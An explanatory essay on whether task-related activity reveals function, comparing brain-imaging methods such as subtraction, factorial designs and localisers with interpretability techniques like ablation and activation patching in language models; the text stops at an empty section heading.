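# Whether localised activity during a task shows what a brain region or a model component does

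## What does it mean for a brain region or a model component to have a function?

Functional localisation is the attempt to find out which part of a system does what. Neuroscientists have pursued it for two centuries. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) starts the history with Franz Joseph Gall, a Viennese physician who held that the mind consists of distinct faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. Paul Broca provided the first famous evidence for the idea in 1861, with a patient who lost nearly all his speech after damage to the left frontal lobe but still understood most of what people said to him. Much of the evidence now comes from brain scanners. Researchers compare a region's activity in a target condition with its activity in a control condition, and infer what the region does from the difference (the contrast). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability,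 which studies the internal workings of AI models, now apply the same reasoning to parts of neural networks.

The best-known region in this literature is the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain, just above the cerebellum. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, scanned 15 people and found that 12 of them had an area in the fusiform gyrus that was significantly more active when they looked at faces than at assorted common objects. After locating the area separately in each person, they tested its response to new pictures. In all five people who took this test, the area also responded more to faces than to houses.

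AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the procedure to language models. They ran each model on 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and kept the units (single numbers in the model's internal activations) whose values were most reliably higher for the sentences. Both groups used a localiser, a standard contrast that picks out the parts responding more to one kind of stimulus or task. Whether one group found the part of the brain that recognises faces, and whether the other found the part of the model that handles language, depends on what the instruments record and on what "function" means.

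### What a scanner records

Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygenation of the blood. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal works as a measure of brain activity because blood flow rises locally where tissue is active. After a brief event, the signal takes around five seconds to peak and longer to fade, and the neurons' activity may have changed well before then. The scanner also divides the brain into voxels, small boxes of tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side, and produces one number for the combined activity of the hundreds of thousands of neurons or more in each voxel.

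Researchers usually express that number as a percentage rise over an undemanding baseline, such as staring at a cross. Kanwisher reports that the face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to anything else, and notes that this might mean a rise of 2% for faces and 1% for other things. So the region also responds to houses, but less strongly.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain can separate responses that a scanner would record as one. For *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) recorded more than a thousand samples a second from eight epilepsy patients who had such electrodes for medical reasons. Face-selective sites in the middle of the fusiform gyrus responded on average 33 milliseconds later than those at the back.

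Researchers are still studying how closely blood flow tracks neural activity. In late 2025, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the BOLD signal and estimated oxygen consumption moved in opposite directions in many voxels. It is not yet clear how much of this is physiology and how much is noise in the oxygen estimates. Rises in the signal look more trustworthy than falls, so this is probably less of a problem for the face area, where the evidence consists of rises.

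### What a researcher can read in a transformer

Language models have no such measurement problem. Nearly all the well-known ones are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately; it consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and puts the result through a simple non-linear function. In the usual design both add their output to the list and leave what was there in place. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $x_l$ for the lists as they enter layer $l$:

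$$x'_l = x_l + \text{Attention}_l(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \text{FeedForward}_l(x'_l)$$

This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer can read what earlier layers added to it, and after the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

A researcher can read all of these numbers exactly, on any input, as often as they like. What nobody can read off is which of them belong together as a part. AlKhamissi and colleagues took as their units the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, hence 131,072 units, and the "language network" of such a model is the top 1% or less of them, around 1,300 at most. They could as reasonably have counted feed-forward neurons or attention heads, and would have ended up with a different kind of network. (A voxel is no more natural a unit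 than a coordinate, of course. Its edges belong to the scanner.)

Many interpretability researchers now prefer to work with features. They train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero on any given input. A feature is one such direction together with its strength, and people often find features easier to interpret than neurons. But the decomposition is not unique, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and another training run may divide the same activations differently. They advise researchers to treat the choice of part as a hypothesis in its own right and test it against the alternatives.

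Exact access also makes it possible to overwrite activations, and two operations of this kind recur throughout the field. Let $m(x)$ be some number that summarises the model's output on input $x$, say the probability it gives to the correct next word, and let $a(x)$ be the activation of the part in question. Ablation disables the part, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and the effect is the resulting change in $m$. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value the part takes on another input $x'$:

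$$\text{effect of patching} = m\big(x;\ a \leftarrow a(x')\big) - m(x)$$

Let $x$ be "The key to the cabinets" and $x'$ be "The keys to the cabinets". If patching a single head's output from the plural sentence into the singular one moves the model's prediction from "is" towards "are", then something in that output affects the number of the verb. Repeating this for every part of a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, a fast estimate that multiplies the difference in activation by a gradient, $(a(x') - a(x)) \cdot \partial m / \partial a$. The estimate is accurate where $m$ is roughly linear in $a$, but can mislead elsewhere.

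### Senses of "function"

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, pumping is a function of the heart because it helps explain how the body circulates nutrients. This account is very permissive because the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. If the investigator wants to explain a doctor's ability to diagnose disease with a stethoscope, the heart's thumping noise also has a function.

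The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead define a part's function by its history, as the effect for which selection favoured its ancestors. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood, and the noise it makes is a by-product. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why it makes sense to call it malformed.

These accounts usually give the same answer, but they differ over a region that responds selectively to written words, which Kanwisher lists alongside the face area. The region contributes to reading, so on Cummins's account it has a function in reading. But writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a brain region for it. If the region has a selected function in reading, something other than evolution must have selected it, perhaps learning within one person's lifetime. Training might do the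 same for the parts of a model.

Scientists also use "function" in another sense, for the computation a part performs, which is the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. An adding circuit performs the same computation in a cash register and in an aircraft, but it contributes to different things in each.

Neuroscientists switch between these uses, usually without saying so. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) distinguishes three levels at which they apply the word "function": the behaviour of the whole person (paying attention), a computational step within it (orienting attention), and the activity of a brain part thought to carry out that step. "The function of this region is attention" could refer to any of the three.

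The sense of "function" that matters most for localisation is close to Cummins's. A part's functional role is what it contributes to what the whole system does, rather than what it merely responds to. A full account of that role also includes the computation by which the part makes its contribution.

### Four claims of increasing strength

A researcher who has found a part that is more active during a task might be claiming any of the following.

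1. The part responds differently. Its activity is higher in one condition than in another.
2. The part carries information about the task. Something that the task requires is recoverable from its activity.
3. The system uses that information. Change it, and what the system does changes accordingly.
4. The part performs a specified operation. It turns these inputs into those outputs, and doing so is its contribution to the task.

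Kanwisher notes that most imaging studies show only that a task activates one region more than it activates other regions. Learning what a region is for requires the stronger finding that the task engages the region more than other tasks do, which is what Kanwisher wants to establish for faces.

If a part responds selectively, any reliable difference in its response carries some information, if only about which condition is under way, but most tasks need more. Recognising a friend, for example, requires telling one face from another. Anzellotti and Caramazza (2014) explain in *The neural mechanisms for the recognition of face identity in humans* that once experimenters control for viewpoint and lighting, pictures of different people do not produce significantly different average responses in the scanner. Researchers therefore train a classifier on the pattern across many voxels and test whether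 it can identify whose face was shown. If it can, identity is decodable from the region.

By that method several groups have found identity in the face area, among them Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*. A harder test required information about a person's identity that carried over between different halves of the face. The right anterior temporal lobe passed, and occipitotemporal cortex, where the face area lies, did not. So the face area responds to faces and, as far as that experiment could tell, lacks one kind of information that recognising them calls for. (A pattern finer than a voxel would have escaped it.)

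The same gap could exist among the language units. The localiser would select a unit that tracked only whether strings of letters were familiar words, even though that unit would be useless for deciding whether a verb should be singular or plural. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested their units on scrambled sentences and on nonsense sentences that keep their grammar. They found a profile much like that of the human language regions, which respond most to real sentences and least to scrambled non-words. But that profile is an average over the selected units, so it does not show what information any one of them carries.

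A part can also carry information that the rest of the system doesn't use. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that can be decoded from a representation and information that later stages of the computation use. For example, suppose a neuron in a model is active for sentences and silent for non-words, and its outgoing weights are set to zero. A classifier reading that neuron would tell sentences from non-words every time, but the model's output would not depend on it. AlKhamissi and colleagues found something similar in existing models when they used other localisers to look for units specialised in reasoning and in social inference. In some models, ablating the units they selected did no more harm than ablating random ones.

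The evidence for the brain is rougher. Schrouff and colleagues passed current through 24 face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus while patients looked at a face. At six sites the face became distorted (one patient said that an eye "became someone else's"), and at the other 18 nothing happened. These were bedside reports, which the researchers call anecdotal. Any of those 18 sites may still play a part in seeing a face, because the current may have been too weak or other tissue may have compensated. But if some of them play no part, their selectivity did not distinguish them from the six where the face became distorted.

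A system may depend on a part even though nobody can say what that part does. Damage to either the occipitotemporal cortex or the anterior temporal lobe can leave people unable to recognise faces. Anzellotti and Caramazza warn against concluding that either region represents identity, because the damaged region may only have supplied input to another region that does. Neither region seems to process only low-level detail, since patients with occipitotemporal damage can still describe and draw the parts of a face, and patients with anterior temporal damage have intact basic perception.

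The function of the face area is similarly unsettled. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation*, argue that it represents the face as a whole. Other researchers doubt that its function is specific to faces. They think it distinguishes members of any category that a person knows very well, faces being the category nearly everyone knows best. Kanwisher thinks the evidence rules this out. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, a paper on invented objects that people learn to tell apart in the laboratory, treats the question as still under discussion. Both accounts predict that an ordinary adult's face area will respond more to faces than to houses, so comparing those responses cannot decide between them.

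The same applies to the language units. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1% of them in one model, Mistral-7B, it continued "The quick brown fox" mostly by repeating the word "fool", whereas ablating the same number of random units left the familiar ending intact. The model plainly depends on the language units, but it might break down this way whether they held the grammar of the sentence, or the identity of the last few words, or later layers worked only when the units' values stayed within the usual range. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the supposed operation, then working out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. For example, if certain units compute whether the subject is singular or plural, patching in their values from a plural sentence should change "is" to "are" and leave the rest of the sentence as it was.

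## How is a difference between two tasks turned into a claim about function?

Before brain scanners existed, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used subtraction to time mental steps that nobody could observe, a method he described in *The speed of mental processes* (1868). He found that people took about 50 milliseconds longer to press a key when they had to respond to a light of a particular colour than when they had to respond to any light. In *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* (1998), the neurologist Marcus Raichle credits Donders with being the first to isolate and measure a mental process.

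Teaching slides from Hanover College list Donders's three kinds of trial under his own labels. In an a-reaction, the stimulus and the response are always the same. In a c-reaction, there are several stimuli and only one calls for a response. In a b-reaction, every stimulus has its own response. The c-reaction requires people to identify the stimulus, so subtracting the a-reaction time from the c-reaction time should give the time needed for identification. Subtracting the c-reaction time from the b-reaction time should give the time needed to select a response.

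But a person doing the c-reaction also has to decide whether to press the key at all. Critics also worried that the time needed to press a key may depend on the decision before it. If the press takes 10 milliseconds longer after a judgement of colour, only 40 of Donders's 50 milliseconds are spent on the judgement. His method works only if adding a mental step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion.

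### From reaction times to blood flow

Brain imagers began using subtraction in the 1980s, with positron emission tomography (PET). Researchers inject a volunteer with mildly radioactive water, which collects where blood flow is high. A ring of crystals around the head detects the resulting photons. As Smith and Jonides (1997) explain, two photons that arrive on opposite sides at almost the same moment probably came from the same event, so a computer can reconstruct where in the brain it happened. A scan takes less than a minute, and half the radioactivity is gone after about two minutes, so the same person can do several tasks in one session.

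Steven Petersen and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis published the classic example in 1988. Their four conditions had volunteers stare at a fixation point, stare at it while nouns were presented, repeat each noun aloud, and say a verb that went with each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". The nouns were printed in some scans and spoken in others. Each condition served as the control for the next. *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words* (1989), the fuller report by Petersen, Fox and colleagues, groups the active areas by much the same comparisons.

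| Subtraction | Added step | Areas where activity rose |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns minus fixation point | Taking in a word | Visual areas for printed nouns, auditory areas for spoken ones |
| Repeating nouns minus taking them in | Producing speech | Primary motor and premotor areas |
| Saying verbs minus repeating nouns | Finding a related word, and attending to the choice | Further areas, including parts of the left frontal lobe and the anterior cingulate |

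Petersen and colleagues concluded that separate areas handle the look, sound, pronunciation and meaning of words, with several routes between them. That same year, in *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain* (1988), many of the same researchers proposed more generally that the brain localises the sort of operations that cognitive theories describe, and that a task such as reading combines them.

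### The argument, step by step

For the verb task, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. To repeat a noun, people carry out a set of operations A, such as recognising the word and pronouncing it.
2. To say a verb, people carry out A and one further operation B, finding a word with a related meaning.
3. Adding B leaves the operations in A, and the activity they cause, exactly as they were. (This is pure insertion.)
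4. A region's signal is the sum of the activity that each operation causes there.
5. So if a region's signal is higher when people say verbs, B causes the difference.
6. A region in which B causes extra activity contributes to B.
7. So the region has a function in finding related words.

This reasoning, from a difference in activity between tasks to the function of the active part, is called forward inference. Even if everything up to step 5 is right, the conclusion still depends on premise 6, which could be false because a region might respond to an operation without contributing to it.

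The psychologist Saul Sternberg gives a similar analysis in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003). Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be what the two operations contribute to the signal. The control task then produces $M_1 = u_A$, the target task produces $M_2 = u_A + u_B$, and

$$M_2 - M_1 = u_B$$

Sternberg points out that subtracting one task's measurement from the other's doesn't test any of the assumptions behind the method. The subtraction gives a difference whether or not the tasks differ by a single operation.

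Addition can also fail, as in Sternberg's example of a signal that grows with the logarithm of neural activity. Suppose B adds one unit of neural activity in each of two regions, one starting at 1 and the other at 4. The signal rises by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in the first region and by $\log(5/4) \approx 0.22$ in the second, although B had the same effect on the neurons in both. A researcher who knew how the signal depends on neural activity could convert it back to activity before subtracting.

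Raichle argues that pure insertion is less of a problem for imagers than it was for Donders, because they can look for violations. Reaction times hide what happens to the other steps. A scanner can reveal that a region active during one stage of a series of tasks falls quiet when the task gets harder, and some regions in the word experiments did exactly that. (The original analysis reported only increases, so readers of it could not have known.)

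This helps only when finding a verb reduces activity in a region that pronunciation normally engages, because the image then shows a telltale fall. If finding a verb increases activity there, the image shows a rise that looks just like the one a new operation would produce.

### A region that responds to a combination

A hypothetical region responds 2 (in arbitrary units above baseline) when people see a word, 1 when they speak without seeing one, and 4.5 when they do both.

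| | No word | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 2 |
| Speaking | 1 | 4.5 |

A researcher who followed Petersen's chain would scan only the conditions with a word. Subtraction would then credit speaking with $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$. But speaking by itself produces a response of only 1. The remaining 1.5 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of speaking depends on whether there is a word to see:

$$(4.5 - 2) - (1 - 0) = 1.5$$

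Under pure insertion, the combined response would have been 3. A factorial design reveals the difference because it includes every combination of the two components, so a researcher can measure the effect of each with and without the other.

Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) recommend factorial designs for this reason in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*. They propose measuring a component's effect by its main effect, the average of its effects across the levels of the other component. For speaking, the main effect is $(2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75$. This still includes half the interaction, so they report the interaction as a separate finding.

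Friston, Price and colleagues also found a real case in parts of the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain. These regions became active when people recognised objects, and their response changed greatly when people also had to retrieve the objects' names. Retrieving a name did not activate them by itself. A researcher who studied name retrieval alone would have missed them, and one who subtracted activity during looking at objects from activity during naming them might have concluded that their function was to retrieve names. Friston and colleagues conclude that the regions take part in retrieving names while people are naming objects.

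An interaction is evidence that the steps affect each other, but it doesn't show how. In the imaginary region, the extra 1.5 might come from matching print to pronunciation, or people might look harder at a word that they have to say aloud. A signal that flattens at high levels could not produce the extra response, because flattening makes a combination smaller than the sum of its parts. If the combined response had been 2.6 instead of 4.5, flattening could have explained it.

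The same difficulty affects names for brain regions. In *Imaging neuroscience* (1998), Friston imagines finding a visual region that responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters. The name "word-form area" could be misleading, because the region might respond to any string of letters, and respond more to words only because of input from areas that work out how the string sounds. The region would still be necessary for perceiving words, but it would not recognise them by itself. Friston suggests comparing strings with single letters, both when people silently name what they see and when they don't.

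### Other ways to design the comparison

Factorial designs require tasks in which each component can occur without the other, which is often hard to arrange. Finding a verb related to a noun requires a noun, for example, so Petersen's final subtraction has no simple two-by-two version.

Smith and Jonides describe parametric designs as varying one feature of a task by degrees, such as how much people have to hold in memory. The researcher does this without adding or removing a step, then looks for regions whose activity follows the change. This relies on people doing more of the same thing at each higher level. But someone who can rehearse three letters may switch to grouping them when there are nine.

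Friston describes an experiment in which printed words stayed on the screen for between 150 and 750 milliseconds. Activity in visual areas rose with the duration, but less and less steeply. The neurons may have adapted to words that stayed longer, or people may have paid special attention to the shortest flashes, which would fit the finding that the anterior cingulate was most active for those flashes. The curve alone does not show which explanation is right.

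In another experiment, people responded at different rates. In half of the conditions they thought of words beginning with a letter they had heard, and in the other half they repeated the letter. As the rate went up, a region in the posterior temporal cortex became more active during repetition and less active when people thought of their own words. Averaging over the two tasks could have made the region look uninvolved in either. The opposite slopes were visible because the design was both factorial and parametric, varying the task as well as the rate.

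Conjunction designs address a different weakness, which is that it is hard to find a control task that contains everything except the operation of interest. Cathy Price, Caroline Moore and Karl Friston explain the method in *Subtractions conjunctions and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*. It needs at least two pairs of tasks, with the same component separating the tasks in each pair. One pair might compare naming an object with saying "yes" to it, and another naming a colour with saying "yes" to it. The tasks in a pair may differ in several ways, as long as retrieving a name is the only difference common to both pairs. The researcher then looks for regions that are more active during naming in both pairs.

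So with conjunction, the controls can be less closely matched. But if people find naming things harder than saying "yes", effort is also a common difference. The conjunction can also include an interaction, as when retrieving a name increases activity in visual areas in both pairs. Price, Moore and Friston therefore treat conjunction as a remedy for badly matched controls and use factorial designs for interactions.

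Sternberg recommends keeping to one task, rather than comparing two, and looking for two changes to it that each affect a different process and leave the other alone. He describes a study by Smulders and colleagues (1995) in which people saw a digit and responded with the hand it indicated. The researchers divided each reaction into two intervals, before and after the motor cortex began to favour one hand. Making the digit harder to see lengthened the earlier interval by 34 milliseconds and the later one by only 1. Requiring three key presses instead of one lengthened the earlier interval by 4 milliseconds, within the margin of error, and the later one by 21. This is good evidence for two separate stages, and it doesn't require the assumption that a step can be added to a task without disturbing the rest.

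The inference is harder when both processes contribute to one measurement. Sternberg describes a study of word classification in which two changes to the words had effects of 1.3 and 2.1 microvolts on electrical activity at the scalp, with almost no interaction. He had predicted additive effects from a theory with two separate processes. But in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), the neuroscientist Richard Henson objects that additive effects on a single combined measure do not show whether there is more than one process. A single process that responds in proportion to both changes could produce the same result. The case for two processes is stronger in the word study because the two effects were distributed differently across the scalp, which suggests different sources in the brain.

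### A stricter test across regions

Henson had earlier set out a stricter standard for forward inference, which guards against a common mistake in reading brain images. The mistake is to conclude that two tasks engage different regions because one region passes the threshold for significance in the first task and another region passes it in the second. A region that misses the threshold may still be active. For example, if a task raises activity by 1.0 in one region and by 0.7 in another, with a standard error of 0.4 in each, only the first rise is significant by the usual threshold. But the difference between the two rises is 0.3, with a standard error of nearly 0.6 if the errors are independent, so there is no good evidence that the regions differ.

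In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006), Henson therefore requires a significant interaction between region and task, meaning that the difference in activity between the tasks must differ between the regions. (In the two-by-two example, the interaction was between two components of a task, within one region.) He adds that both regions should change in the same direction from a baseline in at least one of the tasks. Otherwise a single process might excite one region and suppress the other, and the result would look like two processes. The interaction might also arise because blood flow responds more strongly to neural activity in some regions than in others. Henson can rule out that explanation when each region prefers a different task and both tasks change both regions in the same direction from baseline.

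His example comes from research on memory. People trying to recognise words from an earlier list sometimes remember seeing a particular word, and sometimes just know that it was there. According to one theory, the two judgements differ only in the strength of the memory. According to another, they draw on two kinds of memory process. In a study of 11 volunteers, Henson and colleagues found that part of the posterior cingulate was more active for "remember" judgements and part of the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" judgements. In each case, the region was also more active than it was for new words. This pattern is hard to explain by memory strength alone.

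Henson and colleagues suspected that the frontal region was active because people were checking memories they felt unsure about, rather than because it detects familiarity. They ran another experiment in which people rated their confidence. The frontal region was most active when confidence was low, whether people judged the word old or new. Its activity followed the difficulty of the decision, so the original result no longer ruled out a single kind of memory with an added checking process.

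Henson's test is more a way to count processes than to find out what each region does. He notes that, in the extreme case, it doesn't matter which regions differ as long as the overall patterns do. A claim about the frontal region's function also needed the confidence experiment.

### Does subtraction assume what it claims to find?

Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap argued in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind in the Parts of the Brain* (1997) that subtraction is circular. A researcher must already have a correct theory of the mind's components to choose two tasks that differ by one of them. The components must also be separate, and must pass information forward without later steps changing earlier ones. Researchers then claim to have found in the resulting image the components they had assumed.

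The psychologist Max Coltheart holds in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013) that anyone who wants to localise a mental subsystem must define it independently of the images, because otherwise there would be no way to interpret them. On this view, localisation takes its list of mental operations from psychology and does not test that list. The philosopher Dan Lloyd argues in *The current state of the art in imaging thoughts* that looking for the place where memory or vision happens presupposes that such functions have specific places.

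In *Saving Subtraction* (2010), the philosopher Adina Roskies replied that Van Orden and Paap ask too much of a single experiment. Researchers can start with an account of what people do in a task without knowing beforehand that it is true, and revise it when results from other tasks, behaviour or patients don't fit. They can also test whether the steps in the task interact.

Raichle, Fiez and colleagues, in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning* (1994), scanned people before and after they practised saying verbs for the same list of nouns. At first, the task engaged frontal and other regions that repeating nouns did not. After less than 15 minutes of practice, those differences had largely gone, even though the instructions were the same and people were still saying suitable verbs. The verb task therefore did not always add the operation "finding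 a related word". People who had learned the answers presumably recalled them instead of searching again.

Researchers learned this without a finished theory of the mind, which supports Roskies's view, but they could not have learned it from one subtraction. Van Orden and Paap are right about studies in which researchers assume their account of the tasks is correct, make a single comparison and name the active region after the operation they hoped to isolate.

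### When data that fit a theory fail to support it

Suppose a theory holds that people find related words using a special process located somewhere in the brain. A researcher finds that a frontal region is more active when people say verbs than when they repeat nouns, and reports that the theory was right. If the temporal lobe had been more active, the researcher would presumably have placed the process there instead.

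Coltheart calls this the consistency fallacy. Data that agree with a theory support it only if the experiment could have come out in a way that would have counted against it. In terms of probability, a result $D$ supports a theory $T$ only if it was more likely given the theory than given its falsehood:

$$\frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid \text{not } T)} > 1$$

If almost any theory predicts that some region will be more active in one of two different tasks, the ratio for that result is close to 1. The psychologist Mike Page thinks this applies to much of imaging. In *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006), he points out that every serious theory accepts that thinking happens somewhere in the brain. Most theories do not entail a particular location, so finding the location cannot decide between them.

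Coltheart argues that researchers have to add a proposal connecting the theory to the brain, and that the evidence is then only as good as that proposal. Henson's memory experiment relied on the proposal that, if two regions both become more active, a single process should not make one respond more to the first kind of judgement and the other more to the second. If the judgements had differed only in the amount of activity, the result would not have supported the two-process theory. A prediction that some region will be active rarely runs this risk of failure, but a prediction that a particular region will respond more to faces than to hands does.

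### Choosing the region before testing it

To make a prediction about a particular region, a researcher must be able to find it again. This is difficult because brains differ in shape, and the location of a functional region can vary slightly from person to person even after software has aligned the anatomy. If researchers average across people at one location, they may mix the face region in one person with a neighbouring region in another, which makes the average look less selective than the face region is in any one person.

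A localiser avoids this by finding the region separately in each person. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used faces and objects for this in their 1997 study of the fusiform face area. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did the same for language in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (2010), using sentences and strings of non-words, a contrast that other researchers have since taken over for language models. The procedure has four steps:

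1. Run the localiser and compare the two conditions in every voxel.
2. In each person, select the voxels in a given part of the brain that respond reliably more to the target condition.
3. Measure the response of those same voxels in data that played no part in selecting them.
4. Test them on new conditions.

Language needs an extra step because it engages many scattered areas, and it isn't obvious which patch in one brain corresponds to which in another. Fedorenko and colleagues overlaid the maps from all their volunteers to find zones where activity tended to cluster, then selected each person's active voxels within each zone. This gave 13 candidate regions, each present in at least 80% of the volunteers. These regions were more selective than those a standard group analysis found in the same data. They also responded more to sentences than to non-words when people listened instead of reading,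 so the appearance of the letters doesn't fully explain the difference.

Fresh data are needed to measure the preference of selected voxels, because choosing voxels for their apparent preference exaggerates it. Suppose 10,000 voxels have no preference for faces, so any apparent preference is noise. If a researcher keeps those that pass a one-sided threshold of 0.001, about ten will pass by chance. Their average apparent preference will be around 3.4 standard errors, since only extreme values pass. A graph of the data used to select them would show a strong preference for faces, even though the expected preference in new data is zero.

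A fixed region also gives a researcher fewer chances to find the predicted effect by searching. The same voxels have to show the effect in every experiment, whereas without a fixed region the researcher can search the whole brain after each one and report whichever place fits.

New contrasts then rule out explanations that the localiser left open. The pictures of faces and objects differed in many ways besides the presence of a face. Kanwisher and colleagues found that the region responded more to recognisable two-tone faces than to scrambled versions of them, so the amount of black and white in a picture could not explain the response. It also responded more to faces than to houses, which counts against the idea that it responds to any set of pictures from a single category. In another five people, the region responded more to faces with the hair covered than to human hands, so it was not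 responding equally to all body parts.

The region might also respond more to faces because people pay more attention to them. To test this, Kanwisher and colleagues asked the volunteers to watch for the same face, or the same hand, appearing twice in a row. This task required close attention to the hands too, and the region still responded more to the faces. These contrasts leave open whether the region is specific to faces, but each could have produced evidence against that claim. If the hands had produced as strong a response as the faces once people had to study them, attention would have been the better explanation.

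## What does extra activity mean in a system that is never idle?

The comparison of faces with hands was informative because it could have shown no difference. If almost any task changes activity almost everywhere in the brain, finding a change in one region is much less informative. The brain is also active when people lie still and do nothing, so a researcher who reports extra activity has to say what it was compared with.

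### When every region responds a little

The coloured patches on a brain image mark voxels that passed a significance test. Burock (2009), in *Over-Interpreting Functional Neuroimages*, describes a simple version. The researcher estimates a voxel's average signal in each of two conditions, $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$, and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

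Voxels get a colour on the map if their $t$ is large enough, which can happen because the difference is large or because the noise is small. Burock adds that $t$ measures how reliably the signal varies with the conditions, and that the calculation includes nothing about what the tissue does.

The philosopher Colin Klein made a more radical objection in *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging* (2010). It runs roughly as follows.

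1. The test compares the data with the hypothesis that the difference between the conditions is exactly zero.
2. The brain is causally dense, meaning that a change in one region affects most other regions, directly or through a few steps.
3. So a task that changes activity anywhere changes it at least slightly almost everywhere.
4. So the difference is exactly zero almost nowhere, whichever regions contribute to the task.
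5. Whether a voxel passes the test then depends on how large its difference is relative to the noise, and researchers can reduce the noise by collecting more data.
6. So passing the test is not, by itself, evidence that a region has a functional role in the task.

Klein defended step 2 in an online discussion with the philosopher Edouard Machery, who had written a reply called *Significance Testing in Neuroimagery* (2012). To deny it, Klein said, is to believe that activity could change in one region while others did not change "even one little bit". Bence Nanay, another philosopher, objected that on a loose definition almost every system is causally dense, including the population of the Earth, where a few friends of friends connect nearly anyone to anyone. Machery answered that density comes in degrees, and that a system made of separate modules is less dense because influences have to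 pass through more steps. He also accepted a correction from Richard Scheines, who had pointed out that a causal path between two regions does not guarantee that a change in one will change the other. (Influences along two paths might cancel, for example, though it would be a strange coincidence if they did so exactly all over the brain.)

Suppose region A contributes to a task and its signal rises by 1%. Region B contributes nothing, but its signal rises by 0.2% because of its connections. Suppose also that the noise on a single trial has a standard deviation of 1%, and that a voxel passes if its average rise is more than 3.1 standard errors above zero.

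| | 30 trials | 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.18% | 0.045% |
| Chance that A passes | 99% | almost 100% |
| Chance that B passes | 2% | 91% |

With 30 trials, a region like A is about 44 times as likely to pass as a region like B, but with 500 trials it is only about 1.1 times as likely. The extra data therefore makes a pass almost useless as evidence of function.

### Three people, 500 trials each

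Finding out whether real brains are like this takes far more data than usual. According to Discover magazine, researchers typically scan about 20 people, who each do a task a few dozen times. In 2012, Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) published a study of only three people, who each did the same task 500 times. The task combined a simple visual stimulus with a test of attention. The researchers averaged each person's trials, which removes most of the noise.

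They found signal changes that followed the timing of the task in over 95% of the brain, according to the summary on NIMH's *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics* page. To find so many, they had to allow for responses of different shapes. A standard analysis tests for a signal that rises when the task starts, stays high and falls when it ends, so it can miss a region that responds only briefly at the start or whose signal falls during the task. Benjamin Thyreau and colleagues reached a similar result using data from 1,326 people instead of hundreds of repetitions.

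The NIMH group then repeated the experiment in a stronger scanner, with voxels 6.7 times smaller, and gave three people tasks of different difficulty. One did the original task, one looked at the centre of a flickering checkerboard, and one did the same with the checkerboard only in the left half of the display. Bandettini, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues report that about 86% of the grey matter responded significantly in the most demanding task, and that less of it responded in the easier tasks. The most common response was a sustained fall in signal.

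*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, a later study, included scans of people at rest to check whether an analysis this sensitive would find a response in any scan. The resting scans had no response at the rhythm of the task, which was one cycle a minute. Every task produced a response at that rhythm in nearly all regions, including some that nobody expected to play any role. The strongest responses were in the regions that textbooks link to each task, such as the occipital lobe for visual tasks.

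These studies support step 4 of Klein's argument, but not necessarily step 2. Something that affects the whole brain at once could produce widespread responses even if the regions had little influence on each other. For example, people may become more alert or breathe differently at the start of each trial, and both can change blood flow. *Task-related hemodynamic responses in human early visual cortex* describes people attending to a stimulus on one side of the display. The signal also rose and fell every 15 seconds, in time with the trials, in the part of the visual cortex that represents the other side, where nothing appeared. The researchers attribute this to neither the stimulus nor attention to its location. Whether connections or alertness caused such a response matters little for inferring function, because in either case a region can respond to the task without contributing to it.

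### How much the size of a response can tell

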